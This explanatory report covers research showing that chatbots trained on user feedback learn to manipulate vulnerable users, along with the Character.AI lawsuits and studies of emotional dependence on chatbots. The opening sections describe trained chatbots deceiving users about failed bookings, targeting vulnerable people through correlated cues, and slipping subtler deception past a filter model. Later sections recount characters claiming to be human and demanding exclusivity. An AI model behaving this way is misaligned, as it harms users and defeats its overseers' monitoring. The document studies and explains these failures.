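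An example with invented numbers shows how so small a group can have this effect. Suppose candid advice scores 0.6 with every user. Encouraging a harmful wish scores 0.9 with the 2% who are vulnerable and 0.1 with the other 98%. The average reward then depends on whom the chatbot encourages:

- **Nobody:** 0.600
- **Everybody:** 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116
- **Only the vulnerable:** 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.606

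Training favours the last policy because it scores highest. The average score rises by only 1%, so a developer watching it would barely notice the change, but in a conversation with a vulnerable user the score rises by 50%, from 0.6 to 0.9. Having fewer vulnerable users gives the chatbot fewer examples to learn from, but it does not protect those users, because encouragement still scores best with each of them.

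This works only if the chatbot can somehow recognise vulnerable users. If it couldn't, training would favour encouragement only if more than 62.5% of all users were vulnerable, because that is where the average score for encouragement reaches 0.6. The same threshold applies to any group the chatbot can identify. Suppose 90% of vulnerable users mention that they have nobody else to talk to, and 1% of other users do. About 65% of the people who mention it are then vulnerable, so training favours encouraging all of them. The other 35% also get the harmful advice, even though they don't want it or reward it.

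Williams and colleagues tested several kinds of clue, this time with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the red group even faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because the word "gullible" had prompted some caution. In another version, the two groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. Evidently, the chatbot could use any detail that correlated with the ratings to target users, without needing a concept of vulnerability.

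The results also bear on whether such a chatbot intends to manipulate. The chatbot systematically treated the two groups differently, but that alone does not show that it predicted how anyone would react. To investigate further, the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, a man was tempted to return to methamphetamine, and the chatbot's reasoning included a need to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy".

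These passages are weak evidence of intent, although they appear to show it. The chatbot was under instructions to search repeatedly for the root of its motivation, and may have invented one as a result. Other studies have found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from the passages.

### How the safeguards backfired

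The researchers tried two ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. The first was to mix standard examples of safe and unsafe behaviour into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the chatbot's harmful behaviour in the therapy setting did not fall by much. The chatbot did score better on general safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

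The second safeguard used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried four versions, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, the filter changed the kind of deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter model had access to the booking errors, and its instructions defined hiding errors from users as deceptive, yet it still missed many of these replies. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still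 learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that got through. Because a reply must both please the user and look harmless to the filter, training can favour harmful replies that do both.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots two of the sycophancy tests from 2023 and a common test for toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained entirely on vulnerable users. When only 2% of users had been vulnerable, the scores were the same as before training. These tests use quiz questions and unfinished sentences, which contain none of the clues that trigger the harmful behaviour. To detect it, an evaluator would need conversations like those in training, which outsiders seldom have. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) is a recent attempt to measure and detect manipulation that targets vulnerable people.

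### From simulated users to real ones

The experiment shows that training on user feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does. The researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable. Their booking system always failed, and users who tried something risky always enjoyed it. Small language models played the users. The chatbot was also a small model, and a larger one might resist such training better or spot vulnerable users more quickly.

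The experiment also did not reproduce a long relationship, since its main conversations lasted one or two turns. The researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but the training became unstable and the chatbot was not significantly more harmful. The experiment therefore did not test manipulation that builds over weeks, which is the main worry with companion chatbots.

Williams and colleagues respond that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies. This seems plausible, since some people want a chatbot to approve of things they will regret. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. However, those evaluators had no relationship with the models.

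A study at Meta used feedback from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant partly on the "Love" reactions that users could attach to its messages. Users gave one to only about 0.1% of messages, but Meta's assistant had enough users for the researchers to collect 100,000 examples. If 2% of these came from vulnerable people, the reward model would have learned from 2,000 of their reactions. So although real feedback is much sparser than simulated feedback, a large company can still collect a lot of it from a small minority of users.

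The team combined the reward for hearts with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the assistant on real users. The version with the strongest reward for hearts received 28% more hearts than the version without that reward. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score fell too. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The assistant also became more cheerful.

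The assistant had also learned to say goodbye more, because people often gave a heart to a warm farewell. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In the most strongly trained version, the share of replies with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the assistant sometimes repeated its farewells to people who had not asked to leave. This is a mild case of feedback gaming with real users. A companion that begs people to stay does the opposite, which suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on which signal the developer rewards. Han and colleagues measured average effects, which would not reveal harm confined to 2% of users.

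Meta was more cautious with user signals when it trained the characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, state that their goal was engagement, and seven of the eight versions they released between 2024 and 2025 increased it. But their main reward came from trained raters, who judged which replies were more engaging. They also predicted whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation, and used these predictions only to select training examples. They describe using such signals in reinforcement learning as an open problem.

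The reward model scored one version's replies above those of the previous version about 71% of the time, an unusually large margin, yet active users engaged with the new version 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard against an imperfect reward model, and they capped this win rate at 65% for later versions. The cap protects the company against a chatbot that scores well and bores people, but it would not protect users from one that raises engagement by making them dependent.

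Other researchers extended the idea to simulated audiences. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for attention, votes and sales. On simulated social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with a 188.6% rise in disinformation and a 16.3% rise in posts that promoted harmful behaviour, even though the models were told to stay truthful. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studied the reverse case, in which users manipulate the model, and found that a small amount of malicious feedback from a few ordinary users could make a model spread false information to everyone. Both results support the view that feedback is easy to exploit. The theory also gained a prominent real example in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

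While writing their paper, Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people, the death in Belgium and the intrusion at Windsor Castle, involved Chai and Replika, two of the few companies publicly known to train on some form of user feedback. They wrote that the Belgian messages looked consistent with their results and could have come from Chai's engagement training. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but two cases cannot establish it, especially when most companies do not disclose how they train their chatbots. The researchers also mentioned the new case against Character.AI, but as far as they knew, the company had not disclosed whether it trained on user feedback.

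## The lawsuits against Character.AI, 2024–2026

On 22 October 2024 Megan Garcia, of Orlando, Florida, sued the company behind Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its chatbots and that the app's design was to blame. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York brought similar suits. Character.AI and Google, the other main defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. Before the settlement, in May 2025, a federal judge had considered whether a chatbot's words are constitutionally protected speech and whether its app is a product whose maker is liable for defects. Both questions are likely to come up in any similar case.

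### How Character.AI worked

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed conversational language models at Google, which declined to release their chatbot. They left in November 2021 to found Character Technologies, according to Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024). The company launched Character.AI on the web in September 2022 and later as a mobile app. By March 2023, investors valued the company at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

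On the app, people talk to characters that play fictional figures, celebrities, teachers or therapists. Users have written millions of these characters, including parents, girlfriends and "unrequited love", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. To make one, a user types in a name, a description and a definition. Garcia alleges that the company's own programming and training data still determine most of what such a character says. Section 230, a US law, generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, but her lawyers argued that the company's own system produced the characters' words.

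Character.AI had over 20 million monthly users in 2025, most of them young, according to *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns on technology harms. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. It was free to use, and a $9.99 monthly subscription gave faster replies and exclusive content.

On 2 August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal with Google. Google licensed Character.AI's language model, rehired both founders and hired several other key employees. Garcia's complaint, which cites press reports, says the company changed how it trained its chatbots around this time. It had previously used a "closed-loop strategy", in which it built its own model, ran the characters on it and fed data from their use back into training. It then switched to giving extra training to freely available models, such as Meta's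 Llama.

The closed loop would have covered the period when Sewell used the app, but "usage data" could mean two things. If the company trained the model to imitate past conversations, the model would have learned whatever users and characters tended to write. If it rewarded the model for replies that kept people talking, the system would have had the same incentive to manipulate users as Chai's system. Garcia's allegation is consistent with either kind of training.

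### What Garcia alleged

Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen. Garcia alleges that he was addicted within a couple of months. In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he felt he had fallen in love with the character, that he could not go a day without it, and that both of them became depressed when apart. He spent more time alone in his room, left a school basketball team and did worse in class. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and suspected social media as a cause.

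His parents took his phone away on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found the phone and told the Daenerys character that he would come home to her. The chatbot replied that he should come home as soon as possible, and he died shortly afterwards.

The messages are the easiest part of this account to check because the app recorded them. In an earlier conversation, Sewell told the character that he would keep living and try to get back to it. The chatbot asked him to stay faithful and not to entertain romantic interest from other women. A demand for exclusivity could well deepen a lonely teenager's dependence. But, as in the Belgian case, the model may only have been imitating romantic fiction, and it could have written "come home" without representing what the boy meant by it. Garcia's lawyers chose these excerpts from ten months of use, so the excerpts do not show how typical such replies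 were.

Garcia blames specific features of the app. The characters stuttered and wrote "Uhm", and three dots appeared while they seemed to type. Many insisted that they were real people when users asked, and some presented themselves as licensed therapists. The app did not confirm ages and gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content. Characters also had sexualised conversations with Sewell, although he was a child. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) argued that such features were deliberate, including a memory that captured a "psychiatric profile" of children.

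Of these allegations, the one that characters claimed to be human is closest to manipulation in the ordinary sense, because that claim conceals what the user is talking to. Developers could have told the characters to say this, but a model trained on human dialogue might also say it unprompted, since people in the training text normally describe themselves as people.

The suit based several legal claims on these complaints. Two rest on strict liability, which lets a court hold a company responsible for a defective product without proof of negligence or ill intent, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* explains. The table includes a claim against Google that Garcia's lawyers developed after the original complaint.

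| Claim | What Garcia alleged | Decision in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design (strict liability) | The app was unreasonably dangerous, and a safer design would have cost little or nothing more | Went forward, for defects in the app |
| Failure to warn (strict liability) | The company knew of dangers that parents and children did not, and gave no adequate warning | Went forward |
| Negligence | The company could foresee harm to children and did not take reasonable care | Went forward |
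| Negligence per se | The company broke a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16 | Went forward |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Characters passed themselves off as real people and as licensed therapists | Went forward |
| Unjust enrichment | The defendants profited from Sewell's fees and personal data without giving fair value | Went forward |
| Wrongful death | The defendants' wrongdoing caused his death | Went forward |
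| Aiding and abetting (Google) | Google knew that the product was defective and gave substantial help | Went forward |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The defendants' conduct was outrageous and caused severe distress | Dismissed |

### Why the May 2025 order proves no facts

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the whole case. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on their request in *Order* (2025), which she signed on 20 May.

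On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour and decides whether those facts would support a plausible legal claim. If a man alleges that a bakery's bread poisoned him, the judge decides whether he could sue over poisoned bread. She does not weigh evidence about whether the bread was poisoned until later, when both sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses.

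Conway's order states that Sewell became addicted to the app and gives an account of what Google knew. In both cases she was repeating Garcia's allegations rather than making findings, as she explained at the start of her account of the facts. She let eight of the claims in the table go forward, which allowed Garcia to try to prove them.

### The free-speech defence

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. According to Courthouse News, their lawyers argued that "the medium makes no difference" and cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons.

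Conway allowed the company to argue on behalf of its users, who may have a right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of young male customers. She also noted that a chatbot is not a person and has no constitutional rights.

The company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It pointed out that courts already protect video games, in which players also interact with characters. Conway replied that the defendants needed to explain how a chatbot resembles a game in relevant ways. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot. In her view, the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM", or large language model, "are speech".

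She then drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about how social media companies moderate posts. If a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain position, the algorithm carries out a choice that people made about expression. If the company instead tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to determine which posts are hateful, perhaps no person has made that choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the language model's. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She did not rule that it wasn't speech, and the company could have raised the argument again later.

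Free-speech advocates disliked the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the analysis "cursory", and *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that it was wrong. The ruling does seem to contain a tension. Conway accepted that listeners have rights and quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech", not speakers. If so, a reader's interest in a text might not depend on whether a person chose the words. But people wrote the songs and games in the earlier cases, so those cases offer little guidance about text that nobody wrote. An appeals court might have settled the matter, but defendants have no automatic right to appeal at once when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and this one ended before any appeal.

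The free speech defence was also awkward for the company because it would be stronger if staff had chosen what the characters expressed, which would make the messages harder to disown. If training had produced messages that nobody chose, the company could more easily deny deliberate manipulation, but by Barrett's reasoning the defence would be weaker.

### Defects in the app and ideas within it

Under Florida law, strict liability applies only to products. The standard examples are objects such as cars, water heaters and chairs. Courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, and one had refused to apply strict liability to the words and pictures in Dungeons & Dragons. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service.

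Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which a man hit by a passing Lyft driver alleged that the ride-hailing app had distracted the driver. The trial court in that case treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from ideas it conveyed. Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI, holding that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in it, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

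Garcia's complaints about the lack of age checks, reporting tools and content controls clearly concern the app, while the characters' remarks about suicide look more like content. But Conway counted human mannerisms among the design choices, and a character expresses those mannerisms in words. She also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. That reasoning could bring much of the content back into the case.

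The line between design and expression is especially hard to draw for manipulation. A character might, for example, ask a user to stay faithful. If the developers had rewarded the model for keeping people in the chat, and the reward had favoured such requests, the requests would look like the result of a design choice. If the model had learned them from romance novels, a court might see them as expression, but it could also treat the developers' selection of the novels as a design choice. Conway did not have to decide this question, because Garcia had alleged enough ordinary defects for the claim to proceed.

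The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, argues that strict liability compensates visible harm while discouraging AI systems whose larger benefits are harder to see. How far this objection applies to companion chatbots depends on how much good they do, for instance by relieving loneliness.

### What else the judge decided

Conway rejected Garcia's argument that the defendants had a custodian's duty to prevent Sewell's suicide. A hospital can acquire that duty when it takes charge of a patient, but the defendants never had custody of Sewell. Conway accepted a broader negligence argument, that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take precautions.

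The deceptive practices claim also survived in a limited form. Garcia had not specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapist characters held licences, so Conway relied on the allegation that he thought the characters were real. That belief may matter less to psychology than to law, since people can grow attached to a chatbot they know is a program.

Google argued that it had only invested in Character.AI and supplied services. Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and provided computing power without which the product would not have existed. Conway held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as the maker of a component and for aiding and abetting. To win on aiding and abetting, Garcia would have had to prove that Google actually knew of the defect. Conway thought such knowledge was plausible because Google employees had researched the dangers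 of its language models.

Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress for two reasons. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact, and everything here had happened on screens. The conduct was also directed at Sewell, and his mother was not present. Conway postponed deciding whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the two founders. She dismissed Google's parent company, Alphabet, because Garcia no longer wished to sue it.

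### The other families and the states

Two Texas families sued in December 2024. Their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) concerns J.F., who was 17, and B.R., who was 11. J.F.'s mother alleges that characters encouraged him to harm himself, blamed his parents and persuaded him not to seek help. According to the suit, one character told him that murdering his parents would be a reasonable response to their limits on his screen time. The families also allege sexual exploitation, and they asked the court to take the app offline until the company fixed it.

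Unlike Garcia, the Texas families allege that the chatbot turned a teenager, J.F., against his parents and his church. Isolating someone from other people is a familiar technique of human manipulators. The alleged behaviour could also be crude sycophancy, because a teenager who complains about his parents invites agreement. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether the characters also criticised parents when teenagers spoke well of them. The families attribute the behaviour to the company's choices in "data, training, and optimization", a phrase broad enough to cover both an instruction from a developer and a habit that the model learned.

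Parents in Colorado and New York also sued, alleging that the company's chatbots had harmed their children. By October 2026 a state had sued the company too, according to WORLD's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy after parents, state sue* (2026). A state can usually enforce consumer protection law without proving that a product caused a particular death, and it isn't bound by a family's decision to settle.

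### The company's restrictions on minors

Around the time of the Google deal, and before Garcia sued, Character.AI stopped marketing the app as suitable for children under 13. As more lawsuits followed, it added safety features for teenagers, including parental controls. In October 2025 it announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters and introduce a new age-checking system. The US Federal Trade Commission was already investigating how chatbots affect children and teenagers.

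The company described the ban as a precedent that put teenagers' safety first. The ban may also have protected the company from further suits, as Nolan notes in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026), so it is not an admission that the chats had caused harm. Lawyers for the families doubted how well the company would carry it out and worried about young users who depended on the characters and would suddenly lose them. Replika's adult users had taken a similar loss badly in 2023, and there is no obvious reason to expect teenagers to cope better. The ban was a sensible safety measure, but it could still hurt some of the children the company had let become dependent on its chatbots.

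### The settlements of January 2026

In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle with Garcia. ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit* reported that the agreement also covered the families' suits in Texas, Colorado and New York. The terms were confidential, and the court filings contained no admission of liability. JURIST reported that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit for good cause. Families were also pursuing similar claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT.

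A settlement is poor evidence about who was right, because companies settle strong claims when they fear losing at trial but also settle weak ones to avoid the expense and publicity.

A jury in the Florida case would have had to decide whether Sewell would have died if he had never used the app. His journal and last messages suggest the character mattered a great deal to him. But he also had a diagnosed mood disorder and had just lost his phone, and distress may have both drawn him to the app and resulted from using it. Garcia would also have had to connect the death to particular defects. An age check, for example, would not have kept a 14-year-old out of an app with a minimum age of 12, although it might have let the company give him a more restricted version. Better warnings might have helped more, since Garcia alleges she would have stopped him from using the app if she had known of the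 danger.

The settlements also left open whether any manipulation was designed or learned. To decide that, a court would have needed to see the Daenerys character's instructions, the company's training text and the behavior it rewarded in training. Internal tests might have shown whether staff knew that characters made romantic demands on users, and whether those demands made people stay longer. A trial might have made such records public, but it might still not have answered the question, because a jury can find a product defective under strict liability without deciding whether anyone intended the defect.

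### Bankruptcy and sale

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 allows a company to keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would shut the platform down if it could not find a suitable buyer.

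The lawsuits were probably one of several causes of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Reports such as CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) emphasized them, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that the chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". But in a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company listed its high costs first, followed by "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company owed more than $50 million and attributed its failure to the cost of development.

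The company announced the results of an auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid over $32 million, in cash and other consideration, for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney bid $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds. Two years earlier, Google's deal to obtain a licence and hire the founders was worth $2.7 billion.

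Character.AI has asked to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. Anyone with an existing claim would then normally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, not from the new owner. Filing for bankruptcy also halts most private suits against a company. A state can usually continue to enforce its laws, but it cannot simply collect a money judgment.

The bankruptcy court is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete them at the end of the month. Existing adult users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the accounts and data of users under 18 would not pass to the buyer.

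## Studies of emotional dependence, 2025–2026

Megan Garcia alleged that Character.AI had made her son dependent on a chatbot, but a boy who was already unhappy might also have sought one out. The same uncertainty applies to every survey that finds heavy users lonelier than light users. Loneliness may lead people to chatbots (selection), chatbots may make people lonelier (causation), or both may happen to the same person. In a survey of 404 regular companion users, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, while neuroticism, social network size and problematic use helped explain it. That result weakly suggests selection, but a single survey cannot show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

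Researchers can learn more by following the same people for months. Random assignment is better still, because it spreads lonely people about evenly across the groups, so a later difference probably comes from the chatbot.

### What questionnaires and usage data miss

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort in a way that is hard to give up and that displaces other people or activities. No single measure covers all of this. A trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI used four questionnaires, on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic chatbot use. Each was scored as an average, on a scale of 1 to 5 for dependence. A dependent person may not notice their own habits or admit to them, so questionnaires can miss dependence.

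Usage data avoid that problem but show little about why people use a chatbot. A count of minutes doesn't distinguish an hour of Spanish practice from an hour of confiding. OpenAI therefore also used 25 automatic classifiers, which are language models that check a conversation for signs such as pet names, affection or requests for support. They can detect that a user calls the chatbot a friend, but not that she has stopped seeing her human friends. In the trial, one flagged message marked the whole conversation, so long conversations were more likely to be classified as emotional.

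A behavioural test can help assess emotional dependence. At the end of one British trial, researchers let participants choose whether to spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot. But a goodbye may only be politeness, since people also say "please" to chatbots.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Two 2025 papers report the trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues) gives the full account, while *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues) combines the trial's results with data on ordinary ChatGPT users. The papers share many authors, some of them OpenAI employees.

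The researchers recruited 2,539 people, gave them ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants received $100 for finishing, and 981 did. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT: text only, a reserved, professional voice, or a more engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, practical prompts, such as learning to budget, or a free choice of topic. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

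In their revised paper, Fang and colleagues report that neither the version of ChatGPT nor the task had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use. With about 327 people per version, the trial could reliably detect differences of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores between people), but it could have missed smaller ones. Participants were on average less lonely at the end of the month and also socialised less. Because the trial had no group that went without ChatGPT, it cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change.

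Phang and colleagues report that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after an adjustment for time spent with the chatbot. The adjustment undermines the comparison because participants chose how long to talk after the researchers had assigned them a version, so text and voice users who talked for the same length of time may be quite different kinds of people. The revised finding of no significant effect is safer to rely on.

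The trial's best-known result is that the heaviest users socialised less by the end and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. Most participants used the chatbot for little more than the required 140 minutes, but a few used it for far longer. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.22, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

This result comes from a randomised trial, but the trial did not randomise how much people used ChatGPT. People who socialised little at the start used it slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). This selection does not seem to explain the whole pattern, because longer use still predicted less socialising after Fang and colleagues adjusted for initial socialising. But that adjustment cannot account for events during the month, such as a breakup that might lead someone to both stay at home and talk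 to ChatGPT for hours.

Assigned use may also differ from use that people choose. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (2026) analyses a 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same three kinds of task. Emotional support made up 43% of conversations among people given personal prompts and about 10% among those free to choose a topic. The paper concludes that this support is better only for people who chose it, but shifts preferences even among those who did not. If so, trials that assign topics will tend to underestimate how much chatbots help people who seek comfort from them, and may also underestimate those people's dependence.

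### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

For their other study, Phang and colleagues ran the classifiers on more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. They compared a random sample of people who used the voice mode with "power users", who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice on at least one day. In 4,076 replies to a short survey, power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group called it a friend.

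Even among about 6,000 power users, most people rarely or never showed most of the signs. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. Over three months, emotional use generally stayed level or declined, though it grew for a small group. Heavy use is therefore not the same as emotional use, and an average over all users would hide the few who show the signs often, who matter most here.

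The study also found that, in ordinary use, most of the classifiers detected emotional signs three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. When the researchers assigned voice or text at random in the trial, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations. Phang and colleagues infer a selection effect, in which people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it by voice. The link between heavy use and loneliness might also shrink if researchers could assign heavy use at random.

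### Experiments on relief from loneliness

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from four experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had heard from Replika's chief executive and investors that the app made people less lonely. In two other studies, they looked for mentions of loneliness in real chats and in app reviews.

The central experiment measured loneliness before and after a single session. Talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger, and better than watching YouTube. Another group did nothing, and a further group talked to the chatbot but believed it was human. In a second experiment, people talked to a companion over seven days, which reduced their loneliness throughout the week compared with a control group.

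A third experiment compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a very basic chatbot. Relief from loneliness depended partly on how well the chatbot held a conversation, but more on whether people felt heard. Weizenbaum had noticed something similar in ELIZA's users. Asking people about loneliness before they used the chatbot might have prompted them to report an improvement, so in the last experiment the researchers asked only afterwards, and they still found a benefit.

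Participants expected less relief than they got, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the results. But the experiments lasted a week at most, and relief after a conversation may not make someone less lonely in the long run. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* quotes a researcher who compares AI companionship to a "social snack", which eases loneliness without satisfying the need for connection. It could still help someone who would otherwise have no company, but it becomes harmful if it replaces human relationships.

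In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. De Freitas reports in his review that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This counts against the idea that companions are addictive for everyone, although a trial of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

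### A trial that varied warmth

The MIT and OpenAI trial changed ChatGPT's manner with written instructions, which a user's own messages can partly override. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had finer control. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, that corresponds to trying to befriend the user. Adding this pattern while the model writes makes it joke, claim feelings and show a personal interest in the user. Subtracting it makes the model cold and formal. By varying how much of the pattern they added or subtracted, the researchers set the model's warmth at five levels.

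The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the settings and to a topic, either personal and emotional matters or British politics. They asked participants to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table shows the differences between people with warm chatbots and people with cold ones. All rows except the last two are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

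| Outcome | Warm compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The researchers assigned warmth at random, so differences between the people who used each chatbot probably don't explain these results. A developer's choice of how warm to make a chatbot can increase users' attachment, at least modestly, without any lasting gain in their health. Warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation, which fits the loneliness experiments, but this benefit shrank over the month.

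People enjoyed the warm chatbots less over time. Warm chatbots scored 11 points higher than cold ones for being engaging in the first conversation, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. But sadness at parting increased, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues draw on addiction research, which separates liking something from wanting it. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and called this a sign of dependency formation.

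The 23% figure is easy to overinterpret because every participant fell into one of four profiles, depending on whether wanting and liking went up or down. Someone who became slightly sadder about parting and slightly less charmed by the chatbot could be among the 23% without being clinically dependent. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. About one more person showed this profile for every 23 who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. For warm chatbots combined with emotional topics, which is closest to how people use companion apps, it was one more person for every 11.

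Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest chatbot put people off. The team also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were warmer. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from neutral to the setting with the strongest effects.

This helps explain how ordinary training could produce attachment nobody planned. Developers usually collect ratings of single conversations, where a warm chatbot has its largest advantage. A reward model trained on these ratings would overestimate how much people will enjoy warmth after a month, and the ratings would not measure how sad they will be to lose it.

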